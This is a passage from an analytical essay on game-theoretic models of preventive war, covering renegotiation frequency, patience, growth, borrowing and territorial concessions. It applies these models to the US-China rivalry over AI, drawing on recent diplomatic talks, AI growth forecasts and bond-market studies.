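The shifts could also be small by the standards of the bargaining model. Suppose a state's economy grows from 50% to 60% of the size of its rival's over ten years, just enough to meet Lee's criterion. If its chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined GDP, that chance rises from 33% to 37.5%. It grows by about 1.2% a year, far below the 4.2% under which a peaceful bargain always exists in the example. Some of the actual shifts were no doubt larger, but one this slow could not have caused a preventive war unless military prospects were changing much faster than GDP.

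Lee's explanation for the wars suggests how that could happen. Some declining states had what Lee calls a maneuver strategy, a plan to win quickly by getting around or breaking through the enemy's defences and cutting off its army. The others had only an attrition strategy, a plan to wear down the enemy's main forces in a long war with heavy losses. All five declining states with a maneuver strategy attacked. A state with such a strategy expects to win without heavy losses, but the strategy may stop working once the rising state has enough troops to cover its weak points. A gradual change in resources can then produce a sudden fall in the declining state's chance of winning.

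The evidence mostly contradicted the other half of Lee's theory, which predicted that power shifts would pass peacefully when the declining state had only an attrition strategy. Five out of seven such shifts ended in war. The rising state attacked in four of those five, which preventive war doesn't explain. A declining state may sometimes provoke its rival into attacking first so that the rival gets the blame, but it is hard to believe that Britain and France did this in 1939.

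Even so, the strategic theory correctly predicted both whether there would be a war and who would start it in seven cases. Power transition theory, which predicts that a dissatisfied rising state will attack as it catches up with the dominant one, was right on both in only two. All six pairs in which one economy remained much larger than the other went to war. That result fits poorly with power transition theory, which is built around equality, but it is compatible with the bargaining model, in which equality has no special effect.

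Lee left out the years after 1945 because nuclear weapons might have changed how states weigh going to war. By the same economic measure, the United States declined relative to the Soviet Union between 1946 and 1961, and the Soviet Union declined relative to the United States between 1970 and 1985. The superpowers did not go to war with each other in either period. Adding these two cases would bring the record to ten wars in fourteen shifts, but it would not show whether nuclear weapons prevented a war between them.

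A state's political system might also matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, by Schweller (1992), claims that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. Declining democracies had instead accommodated their rivals, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. The claim covers few cases and predates the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Lee suggests might count as a preventive attack by the United States. Still, a model with two states and a fixed shift in power leaves out alliances and rearmament, which may explain some of the peaceful cases.

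More case studies may not settle the question. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) argues that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to prevent an unfavourable change in the balance of power. He openly assumes the theory of preventive war is valid and uses it to interpret incomplete evidence about Russian motives. That is a reasonable way to study a recent war, but it can't also test the theory.

Even if preventive wars are rare, they may account for a large share of the harm from war. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, finds that commitment problems produce unusually long and deadly conflicts. A declining state that fights to stop its rival's rise has a reason to keep fighting until it either wins decisively enough to prevent that rise or loses. Wars between states that only disagree about their relative strength tend to be more limited, because the fighting shows who was wrong. The roughly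 10% of wars in the past two centuries that were both long and intense caused 86% of all deaths in battle.

In the model, a larger d leaves more to bargain over, so these costs should have made the wars easier to avoid if leaders had expected them. But on the conventional view, the governments that went to war in 1914 expected a short war.

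## Does renegotiating more often keep the peace?

If a long shift in power is dangerous because of its total size, dividing it into smaller steps shouldn't help, because the declining state considers all the steps together when deciding whether to fight. Slantchev's lecture sets out the usual argument for peaceful adjustment, which is that rivals who meet often enough can divide a gradual shift into steps too small to fight over. That argument is right only about each step by itself.

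To see how the length of a period matters, suppose that benefits arrive evenly through the year and the two sides meet every h years, so h is 1/12 for monthly meetings. A benefit τ years away keeps a fraction e^(−rτ) of its value, where r is the discount rate. This is the same discounting as before, written to work for any length of time. In the example, r is 4.08% a year, so e^(−r) is 0.96. The formulas below are derived from the published models of Fearon, Powell and Krainin, not quoted from them.

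### Why small steps look safe

Powell's one-period condition compares the shift in power between two meetings with the bargaining surplus. With all amounts as yearly averages, no deal can hold if

e^(−rh)·p(h)(1 − d) − p(0)(1 − d) > d

Here p(0) is the rising state's chance of winning today, and p(h) is its chance at the next meeting. If power moves smoothly, p(h) gets closer to p(0) as the period shrinks. Since e^(−rh) also gets closer to 1, the left side falls towards zero. The right side stays at d, because war destroys a fifth of everything however often the two sides meet. Once the period is short enough, the condition can't hold at any point in the shift.

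Suppose the rise from 33% to 90% in the earlier example happens evenly over one year. If the rivals meet once a year, they face a single step of 57 points, and the condition for war holds. If they meet twice a year, each step is about 28 points, and the condition still holds. If they meet three times, each step is 19 points, and it no longer holds. The states' strength and patience are the same in each case, as is the damage a war would do. Increasing only the number of meetings makes a case of certain war appear safe.

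### The rivals can spend the surplus only once

Krainin's multi-period condition gives a different answer, because it counts the shift over any length of time, not just up to the next meeting. With e^(−rτ) in place of δᵀ, where τ is the number of years that have passed, and both sides divided by 1 − d, it becomes

e^(−rτ)·p(τ) > p(0) + d/(1 − d)

War is unavoidable if the inequality holds for any τ, and the inequality no longer depends on h, the length of the period. For the one-year rise to 90%, the left side is 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and the right side is 0.33 + 0.25, or about 0.58. The declining state therefore attacks whether the two states meet once that year or 365 times.

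The one-period condition misses this because it counts the same surplus again at every meeting. At each of the twelve monthly meetings, the new step is small compared with everything that peace will save from then on. But the rivals have only one surplus, worth about five years of benefits, to cover all twelve steps. Powell's verbal description is more accurate than the formula. He writes that buying off a rival may take a series of concessions over several periods, and that the state making them will go back on the remaining ones once it is strong enough.

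Renegotiating more often hardly changes the thresholds from the yearly model. A rise to 90% makes war certain if it takes less than about 10.6 years, which fits the earlier finding that ten years is too fast and eleven is just slow enough. For a steady rise, the threshold is 5.06 points a year with yearly meetings and 5.05 with daily ones.

A deal that fails this test will still fail if the rivals meet more often. Rivals who switch from yearly to monthly meetings keep all the old dates and add eleven more each year on which the rising state could threaten war. So any shift in power that makes war unavoidable with yearly meetings also makes it unavoidable with monthly ones.

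### When the rising state makes every offer

The test above assumes that the declining state will get as much as possible later. If the rising state makes every offer, the declining state can expect only its war value from the next meeting on. Putting e^(−rh) in place of δ in the earlier condition for that case, and rearranging, shows that the declining state attacks if

p(h) − p(0) > (e^(rh) − 1)[p(0) + d/(1 − d)]

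When h is small, e^(rh) − 1 is almost exactly rh. Dividing both sides by h turns the left side into the speed at which p is rising, so war follows if p rises faster than

r[p + d/(1 − d)] a year

With the example's numbers, the limit is 0.0408 × 0.583, or about 2.4 points a year. Meeting more often than once a year leaves it unchanged.

| Time between meetings | Rise before the next meeting that satisfies the one-period condition | Rise before the next meeting that causes war if the rising state makes every offer | Largest peaceful rise over five years if it does |
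|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 38 points | 13.2 points | 13.2 points |
| One year | 27 points | 2.4 points | 13.2 points |
| One month | 25 points | 0.2 points | 13.2 points |
| One day | 25 points | 0.007 points | 13.2 points |

If the rivals meet twelve times as often, each step shrinks to about a twelfth of its size, but so do the benefits that the rising state can hand over before it sets the terms again. The five-year totals in the last column are identical because the limit compounds like interest. A bank that adds interest daily instead of yearly, at the same effective annual rate, pays the same amount after five years.

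The limit on how fast power can shift peacefully increases as the rising state gets stronger, to about 3.5 percentage points a year once that state has a 60% chance of winning. A peaceful rise from a 33% to a 90% chance still takes at least 16.6 years when the rising state makes every offer, six years longer than when its rival keeps the later surplus. Changing the bargaining procedure could therefore make a much faster shift safe, which renegotiating more often could not do.

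All this assumes that power shifts smoothly. If the rising state's chance of winning jumps overnight, the whole jump happens between two meetings, however close together they are. With very frequent meetings, a jump of more than d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points, makes war certain under any procedure. Powell derives the same expression for a related case, in which control of a mountain pass or river suddenly changes the balance of power.

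If the rising state makes every offer, frequent meetings make peace harder to keep when power jumps. Rivals who meet once a year can stay at peace through a sudden jump of two points, but rivals who meet every month can't. Just before the jump, the rising state can offer only one month's benefits, and a month later it will be stronger and free to set new terms.

The advantage of renegotiating less often comes from how the model defines a period, so it doesn't by itself support long treaties and few meetings. In the model, nobody can change the terms or start a war until the next period begins, so a longer period is also a longer commitment. Real states can make demands at any time. Cancelling meetings would help only if something else held the rising state to the deal, and two sides with such a guarantee could use it to solve the commitment problem directly.

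### What frequent meetings do achieve

Frequent meetings do keep the terms of a deal from becoming outdated. The bargaining range for the rising state's share runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. It is always d wide, but it moves up as p grows. If p rises by ten percentage points a year, the range moves up by 0.1(1 − d) a year.

| Time from now | Rising state's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Most its rival will concede |
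|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 33% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 1 year | 43% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 years | 53% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 years | 58% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The fixed share that lasts longest is the highest one the declining state will accept today, 0.47. It stops being enough for the rising state when the bottom of the range reaches today's top, which means the range has moved up by its full width, d. Each one-point rise in p moves the range up by 1 − d points, so p must have risen by d/(1 − d), or 25 points. At ten points a year, that takes 2.5 years.

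Any other starting share fails sooner. A share of 0.37, the middle of today's range, lasts 15 months. A share of 0.27, the least the rising state will accept today, fails almost at once. A declining state that wants to keep the whole surplus by offering only the minimum its rival will accept would therefore have to revise the terms constantly. If war destroyed a tenth of the benefits instead of a fifth, even the longest-lasting share would fail after about 13 months.

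A rising state may delay an attack even after the terms become stale. At ten points a year, each year of growth adds about two full years of benefits to the state's war value, so it has good reason to wait until its growth slows. But once its share falls below what it could win by fighting, it can credibly threaten war if it doesn't get new terms. If its rival still refuses to revise the deal when the growth ends, fighting becomes the better option.

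If the rising state's chance of winning grows by ten points a year and stops at 63% after three years, the state could then get 0.51 a year by fighting. A permanent deal made today could give it at most 0.47, so that deal would eventually fail. If the two sides can revise their terms, a peaceful bargain exists, provided the declining state keeps enough of the surplus. The left side of the multi-period condition is 0.56, just below the 0.58 at which war becomes certain.

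If the same shift lasted more than about 3.4 years, no schedule of meetings could prevent war. If the rising state made every offer, the declining state would attack at the start, because ten points a year is far above the limit of 2.4. To keep the peace, rivals must revise their terms if a shift outlasts them, but revision is enough only if the whole shift is small enough to pass the tests above.

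In the model, the rivals don't need to meet to adjust their shares. Both sides know exactly how power will shift, so they could write a schedule of changing shares into the original agreement, with each change taking effect once the balance of power supported it. Regular meetings are more useful when power shifts in ways nobody predicted, or when neither government wants to sign a list of its future concessions.

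### How often do real rivals revise their terms?

Formal treaties are slow, though the time they take can vary, as three agreements between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons show. The last column shows the 25 points divided by the number of years from the first talks to entry into force. If a war would have destroyed a fifth of the benefits, this is the fastest steady shift in power that would have left at least one set of terms acceptable to both sides throughout the process.

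| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total time | Fastest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2 years 11 months | 9 points a year |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12 years 6 months | 2 points a year |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year 9 months | 14 points a year |

This standard is harsh, since negotiators can change their positions while they talk, but the text is fixed once they sign. New START took another ten months to enter into force, and START I took three years and five months. If power had been shifting by ten points a year, any division of the benefits fixed at the signing of START I would have been out of date by the time the treaty entered into force.

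The United States and China now discuss AI more often than this, but their talks have produced much less. They held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced another, which was part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. If there was no other formal AI dialogue in between, the gap was 28 months.

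The planned interval is much shorter. At a summit in Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the next round as due that month.

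The two presidents have also met often. Their November meeting in Shenzhen was the third summit of the year, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

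Leading AI companies release new models at about the same pace as these meetings. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. If a company releases a model every three months, a negotiation as quick as New START's would span seven of its releases, and one as long as START I's would span fifty.

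Release dates are a poor measure of military power, because a new model may barely affect a country's chance of winning a war, and armed forces need time to put it to use. But the comparison does show that a treaty about what particular models can do might be out of date before it took effect. A treaty that divides benefits would become outdated only as fast as the balance of power shifted.

Talks every two months would be frequent enough for almost any smooth shift if each round could revise the terms. A share in the middle of the acceptable range would fall outside it before the next meeting only if p rose by more than 12.5 points in two months. But so far there are few terms to revise. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to EconoTimes, public statements about the incident channel don't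 explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't compensate a declining state for lost power.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September round also left out US export controls on advanced chips. These controls affect how quickly China can build computing power, so they are probably closer to the real dispute than incident alerts. The two governments can change terms quickly when they choose to. The Xinhua list also includes a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement. They could probably revise chip controls just as quickly, but a concession on chips could itself change the future balance of power.

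## How do patience, growth and borrowing change what can be offered today?

What a rising state hands over to its rival today is the only part of its offer that doesn't rely on a promise. In the models so far, that is at most one year's benefits. How much these benefits are worth to the declining state depends on how it weighs the present year against all later ones.

### Why patience makes war more likely

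For a patient state, one good year does little to make up for a long decline. If the rising state makes every offer and the two sides meet once a year, the largest yearly rise in its chance of winning that it can compensate for is

(1/δ − 1)[p + d/(1 − d)]

Here δ is the declining state's discount factor, and the part in square brackets is again 0.583 in the example.

| Declining state's δ | This year's share of the value of all benefits | Largest peaceful rise if the rising state makes the offers | Largest peaceful one-year jump if the declining state makes them |
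|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 14.6 points | 39.6 points |
| 0.90 | 10% | 6.5 points | 31.5 points |
| 0.96 | 4% | 2.4 points | 27.4 points |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.6 points | 25.6 points |

Lowering δ from 0.96 to 0.80 makes the tolerable shift six times as large. The declining state loses as much power as before, but most of its losses fall in years it hardly values. A government could easily be this short-sighted. If its leaders discount the future by 4% a year and care nothing about what happens after they leave office, a one-in-six chance of losing office each year would lower their δ to 0.80.

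Patience matters less in the last column because there the declining state keeps the later surplus, and a patient state values that surplus highly too.

This seems to contradict a well-known lesson of game theory, that patience helps rivals cooperate, but both can be true. Rui de Figueiredo's model of two political parties, which Powell discusses, shows why. Suppose a party gets 1 a year when only its own policies are in force, 0.7 when both parties' policies are, and nothing when only its opponent's are. If each party is equally likely to hold office in any year, a party averages 0.5 a year when both repeal each other's policies whenever they can, and 0.7 when neither does. A party that breaks the truce gains 0.3 this year and loses an average of 0.2 in every later year, so it keeps the truce if its δ is above 0.6.

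Now suppose one party holds office nine years in ten. It gets 0.9 a year by always repealing, which is more than the truce offers, so it will keep repealing however patient it is. Patience supports cooperation only if the other side will still be able to retaliate.

Powell reconciles the two results by pointing out that the standard theorems about repeated games assume the players face the same game in every period, so neither side's ability to hurt the other ever changes. A shift in power breaks that assumption. The declining state resembles a party that holds office today but expects to spend most of its future in opposition.

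In the bargaining model, the declining state can retaliate only by going to war, which ends the relationship. A real state might be able to punish a greedy rival by less drastic means, such as cutting off trade, and patience could then help it keep part of the later surplus. That might raise the threshold for a one-year jump in power from 2.4 points towards 27, but not beyond, because the rising state can always get its war value by fighting.

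### When one side is more patient than the other

The declining state's patience determines how much it must receive to keep the peace, and the rising state's patience determines whether it is willing to give that much. In the example, a rising state facing a 2.4-point shift would rather fight than give up a whole year's benefits only if its own δ were below about 0.55. The worst combination for peace is therefore a patient declining state and a very impatient rising one. The political scientist David Edelstein also finds the strongest incentives for preventive war in this case.

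*Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) shows that a difference in patience can cause a war even when power isn't shifting. Its model drops the usual assumption that a war ends at once. While the fighting lasts, each side holds part of what they are fighting over, so a weak and impatient state may fight just to keep its part a little longer.

Suppose a patient state (δ = 0.96) and an impatient rival (δ = 0.80) could fight a five-year war in which each side would lose 0.05 a year. During the war, the patient state would hold 30% of the benefits and its rival 70%. Afterwards, the patient state would have a 90% chance of winning everything. War would be worth the same as a permanent share of 0.78 to the patient state and 0.47 to its rival. These shares add up to 1.25, so no fixed division can satisfy both. If the rival were equally patient, war would be worth only 0.20 to it, and the two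 could agree.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave them the same shares as war would, without the fighting. The impatient state would keep 70% for five years and 10% after that. But after five years, that state would rather fight to keep its 70% for another five than accept 10%. Spaniel and colleagues see the same motive in the Tamil Tigers, who lost Sri Lanka's civil war but governed their own territory for more than two decades during it.

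In their model, peace is certain if both sides are equally patient. A wider gap in patience makes war more likely, as long as the patient side holds much less during the fighting than it expects to win. The gap doesn't cause this problem if the war would be very short, because there is almost no time to hold anything during the fighting, or if it would be endless, because the outcome the patient side is waiting for never comes.

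It is hard to say which of two real governments is more patient. Some political scientists think autocrats generally look further ahead than elected leaders, since they face no term limits and less competition, but an autocrat who fears a coup may not look beyond next month. If secure autocrats are more patient, they should also be quicker to fight when they expect to decline. That would be one reason why, as Schweller claimed, democracies had not started preventive wars against rising challengers.

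### When there is more to divide every year

So far, the benefits have stayed at 1 a year. If they grow by 3% a year, next year's benefits are worth 0.96 × 1.03, or 0.989, today, so growth has the same effect as greater patience. The whole stream is now worth 89 instead of 25. But the rising state can still hand over only 1 this year, so the largest shift it can compensate for falls from 2.4 points a year to about 0.7.

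Long shifts also become harder to get through peacefully when the declining state keeps the later surplus. Without growth, a steady rise from 33% to 90% had to take at least eleven years to stay peaceful, but with 3% growth it would have to take at least 39.

Some forecasts of growth from AI are far higher than 3%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines "transformative" AI by growth in world output of more than 30% a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates long-term growth from what the largest US technology firms are spending, assuming the firms expect to earn it back. The estimate is about 7% a year, with a great deal of uncertainty. At the low end, the paper cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points in total over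 ten years.

At δ = 0.96, if benefits grow permanently by more than about 4.2% a year, they grow faster than the declining state discounts them. The total value of future benefits is then infinite, so a single year's benefits can't make up for any lasting loss of power, however small. Growth at 7% or 30% presumably wouldn't last forever, but even five years at 30%, followed by no growth, would cut the tolerable shift to about 0.7 points.

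The obvious objection is that these sums treat an extra dollar as equally valuable to a poor state and a rich one. If AI makes everyone rich, the two sides may have less reason to fight over who gets more. How much this helps depends on how quickly wealth loses its value:

- If doubling a state's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, the two effects cancel, and growth makes no difference to the tolerable shift.
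- If doubling its wealth cuts that value to a quarter, growth makes the future matter less. The effective δ falls to 0.93 with 3% growth and 0.74 with 30% growth, which would allow shifts of about 4 and 21 points a year.

The second set of figures is only a rough guide. A state that values each extra dollar less than the last would be less willing to gamble on a war, but it would also gain less from one enormous payment this year.

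Even so, the objection is a good one when it comes to income. It is weaker if the rivals are competing for influence, because one state's gain in influence over a region is largely the other's loss, however rich both become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related point that "economic growth" can mean different things. People soon tire of more of what they already own, but might not tire of new goods such as treatments that add decades to their lives.

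### Do interest rates keep up with growth?

Market interest rates give some idea of how growth and patience might move together. A δ of 0.96 corresponds to an interest rate of about 4.2%. If a state discounts the future at the market interest rate, the yearly shift it will tolerate is about 0.58 times the gap between that rate and the growth rate of the benefits. Faster growth narrows the gap only if interest rates don't rise with it.

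In theory, interest rates should rise when people expect to be much richer later, because they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Chow and colleagues point out that fear of extinction would have the same effect, because nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. They also find that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates have tended to be higher when faster growth lay ahead. Their evidence includes inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries.

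*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models growth jumping to 30% a year once transformative AI arrives, and finds that interest rates settle at about 35%. Next year's benefits are then worth 1.30/1.35, or 0.963, of this year's. This is nearly the same as the example's starting δ of 0.96, which assumed no growth, and the tolerable shift would be about 2.2 points a year. If this model is right, even growth this fast would leave the danger roughly unchanged.

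The response could be much weaker, though. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the interest rate on safe assets rises by only about half a point, because people who are unsure how the boom will turn out want safe savings. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. A state that discounted its benefits from AI the way investors discount shares would therefore use a rate about 3.5 points higher than before. The gap would still narrow if growth rose by more than that.

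So far, markets have mostly reacted to AI news in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the time of 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates on these bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

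Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of this study to models that anyone can download and modify, and found that yields moved the other way when those models were released. The combined effect of all AI releases may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests.

The implications of falling yields for the bargaining model depend on why yields fell. On Andrews and Farboodi's simplest reading, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or made investors think an extreme outcome such as extinction was less likely. In the first case, growth and interest rates would fall together and the gap might hardly change. But Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth. One possible reason is that an AI boom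 would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the gap narrowed because growth expectations rose while interest rates fell.

Policymakers have a similar disagreement. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest, the real rate once temporary disturbances have passed. He thinks firms will want more capital and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, and Stephen Miran argue that AI will lower costs enough for the economy to run at lower real rates without overheating. Fast growth with low interest rates is the worse outcome for the bargaining model, because it makes the future more valuable relative to anything a state can offer today.

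The measured effects are still small. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but that the movements around AI news add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Even a fall of 0.35 points would reduce the tolerable shift by only about 0.2 points a year. AI also affects interest rates through spending already under way. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, but that weaker investment in housing is offsetting this for now.

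### Borrowing against future strength

A rising state that can't pay enough today may still be able to borrow. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, compare such a state to a firm that is short of cash but not insolvent, because it will have plenty to pay with later.

Their example has benefits of 1 a year, a discount factor of 0.95 and a war loss equal to half a year's benefits. The discounted total of all benefits is 20. After the shift, the rising state would have an even chance of winning, so fighting next year would be worth half of that total minus the war loss, or 9.5. Discounted to today, that is about nine times this year's benefits. A model that counts only this year's benefits leaves out roughly nine-tenths of what the state could offer if it could borrow against that value.

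Small loans could prevent some wars. The three-point rise in the running example caused a war because the rising state had only 1 of the 1.11 it needed. If it borrowed the missing 0.11 at 4.2%, it could repay the loan next year from its income of 0.49.

Borrowing could in principle cover even the jump from 33% to 90%. If the rising state makes every offer, it will receive 0.92 a year after the jump, but to keep the peace it has to borrow about 10.4 years of benefits now. Repaying that would take 0.43 a year forever, leaving the state 0.49 a year, well above the 0.27 it could expect from fighting now. By Powell's test, no deal could survive a jump this large, but the test assumes that nobody can spend future benefits early.

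Lenders can earn the world interest rate elsewhere, and they charge more if the borrower might default. A loan large enough to prevent a war may therefore be unavailable, or so expensive that the rising state would rather fight. Krainin and colleagues find that larger expected shifts in power remain more dangerous even when states can borrow.

They also find that a small chance of an enormous gain in power is more dangerous than a likely, moderate gain with the same expected size. The declining state demands the same compensation in both cases, but lenders see them differently. Suppose the rising state has to borrow 5 to prevent a war, lenders want 6 back on average, and the state already has future income worth 2.

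| Expected gain from growth | What the state has if growth succeeds | What lenders can expect to get back, at most | Will they lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain gain of 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| A one-in-ten chance of a gain of 55 | 57 | 5.7 | No |

In the second case, the state can't repay the full 6 or more if its growth fails, and the model assumes that a state which can't repay in full repays nothing. Lenders would then lose even the income the state already had. The paper's example is a nuclear weapons programme, which is unlikely to succeed in any given period but would have a very large effect if it did. A country with a small chance of setting off an intelligence explosion would pose the same problem. Steady growth from ordinary uses of AI would be much easier to borrow against.

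When states can borrow, higher interest rates have two opposite effects. They make preventive war less likely if they mean that states care less about the future, but if they only make loans more expensive, war becomes more likely because the rising state can borrow less today. Krainin and colleagues isolate the second effect by raising the world interest rate while holding the states' patience constant.

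There is little direct evidence that credit has prevented wars in this way. A government can pay for a concession from its own income and borrow to build roads instead, so no loan would appear to be for the concession. The paper suggests that the high cost of capital in the Depression may have raised the risk of war before 1939, but it does not test this.

### What could a state pay with in AI, and who would enforce it?

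The lender's identity matters as much as the interest rate. A loan from the declining state itself adds nothing, because the rising state would be promising to repay a rival it will soon be strong enough to defy, which is the same promise that was already worthless. Krainin and colleagues show that loans from other countries that might be drawn into the conflict can't rule out preventive war either. The money has to come from outside lenders that neither side could attack or conquer.

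This distinction helps sort out what an advance payment could be in a rivalry over AI. Cash is the simplest, because once the declining state has it, nobody needs to enforce anything. But the amount needed could be many times what the rising state has available in a single year. Handing over chips or AI models instead would also change who is likely to win a war.

Shares in a rival's AI companies could get around the problem of size, since a small stake today could be worth a fortune later, but only if the rival continued to honor them. A declining state that held the shares would depend on its rival's courts and tax authorities to receive any of that fortune. A government strong enough to ignore a treaty could also seize the shares, tax away the dividends or order the companies to issue new shares to everyone else. Hostile governments can block access to even ordinary financial assets, as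 Western governments did in 2022 when they froze about $300 billion of reserves that Russia's central bank had kept abroad.

A share of future AI revenue is weaker still, because the rising state has to decide again every year whether to pay it. This is the kind of promise that fails in the bargaining model, even if it may look like an advance payment financially. Storing the assets in a neutral country would help only if that country could resist pressure from a state that had just become much more powerful.

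Shares would be more useful if the rising state sold them to outside investors and gave its rival the cash. They would also work better than debt when the possible gain is enormous but unlikely. In the lending example above, investors who owned the state's future income would receive 57 if growth succeeded and 2 if it failed, an average of 7.5. That is enough for the state to raise the 5 it needs, though lenders would have refused. People invest in start-ups that will probably fail for the same reason.

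Investors are willing to commit large sums in the hope of income from AI. Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of US GDP. But these firms are spending the money on data centres, which add to the shift in power instead of compensating anyone for it. The firms also belong to private shareholders, so a government that wanted to pay a rival with their future profits would first have to buy the shares or tax the firms. It would then have to persuade voters to send the proceeds to the country's main adversary.

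Outside investors would need some protection too. Krainin and colleagues' model assumes that states always repay if they can, partly on the grounds that a state that defaults loses access to credit. This is reasonable for a country that expects to need loans again. But a country that AI had made rich enough to pay for everything itself would have much less to lose by defaulting, and lenders who foresaw this would be reluctant to lend.

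## What if the rivals bargain over the sources of power themselves?

In the models so far, power shifts by itself, and the rivals can change only how they divide the benefits. But many things states bargain over are also sources of power. A province supplies taxes and soldiers, so a state that gives one up loses income and also weakens its position in the next negotiation. A country can likewise use AI chips to make money or design weapons. Bargaining over such things could lead to war, because each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse.

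### Concessions that shift the balance

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this expectation is mostly wrong. In his model, two states divide territory worth 1 a year. Each year one of them, the proposer, announces a new border, and its rival accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory from then on, and the rival loses a one-off amount, c, by fighting. The proposer's chance of winning, p, depends on how much territory it held the year before, because it needs time to turn new land into military strength.

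If the proposer held a share xₜ₋₁ last year, the most it can take this year without causing a war is the share xₜ that leaves its rival indifferent between fighting and giving way:

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what the rival could expect from fighting now. The right side is the value of a year of peace on the land it keeps, plus the discounted value of fighting next year at worse odds. The rival can't count on getting more next year than it could by fighting then, because the proposer will again take as much as it can.

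A rival that accepts a demand puts off the damage of war but becomes weaker. If the odds of winning a war change smoothly with the border, the proposer can always find a demand at which these two effects cancel out. The proposer prefers making that demand to fighting, because it keeps everything a war would have destroyed. So the states never fight, whatever the starting border, as long as the territory is also divisible and neither state likes gambling.

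Unlike in the earlier models, the rising state here chooses how fast it grows, so it takes only as much as its rival will tolerate.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and the equation reduces to

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c(1 − δ)²

If δ = 0.96 and the rival would lose 3.3 years of benefits in a war, as in the fixed-cost version of the running example, the proposer gains about half a percentage point a year. If territory had no effect on power, the proposer would take 13 points at once and then stop. The rival therefore resists much harder when its future strength is at stake. It loses those 13 points over 25 years, and the proposer keeps demanding more after that.

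### Peace can end in elimination

A proposer that starts with a third of the territory has all of it after 125 years, without a war. Its rival makes no mistake at any point. At the start, the rival's shrinking share over those 125 years is worth 13.3 years of benefits, exactly what it could expect from fighting. Keeping two-thirds of the territory forever would have been worth 16.7 years of benefits, but the rival has no way to secure that.

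How much the rival loses depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. The table uses the same costs and patience as before, and assumes that two states with equal territory would be equally likely to win.

| Each extra point of territory adds | If the proposer starts with 33% | If the proposer starts with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point to its chance of winning | It ends up with 77% | It ends up with 77% |
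| One point | It has everything after 125 years | It has everything after 113 years |
| Two points | It falls to 13% in about 65 years | It has everything after about 120 years |

When territory has little effect on the odds of winning a war, a state that gives ground doesn't become much weaker, and the border eventually settles. Scholars of international relations call this defence dominance. When territory has a large effect (offence dominance), each concession makes the next one larger. A proposer that starts with 33% of the territory would then have only a one-in-six chance of winning a war, so it has to keep giving up land to avoid one, even though it makes all the offers. If it had started with 40%, it would have ended up with all the territory.

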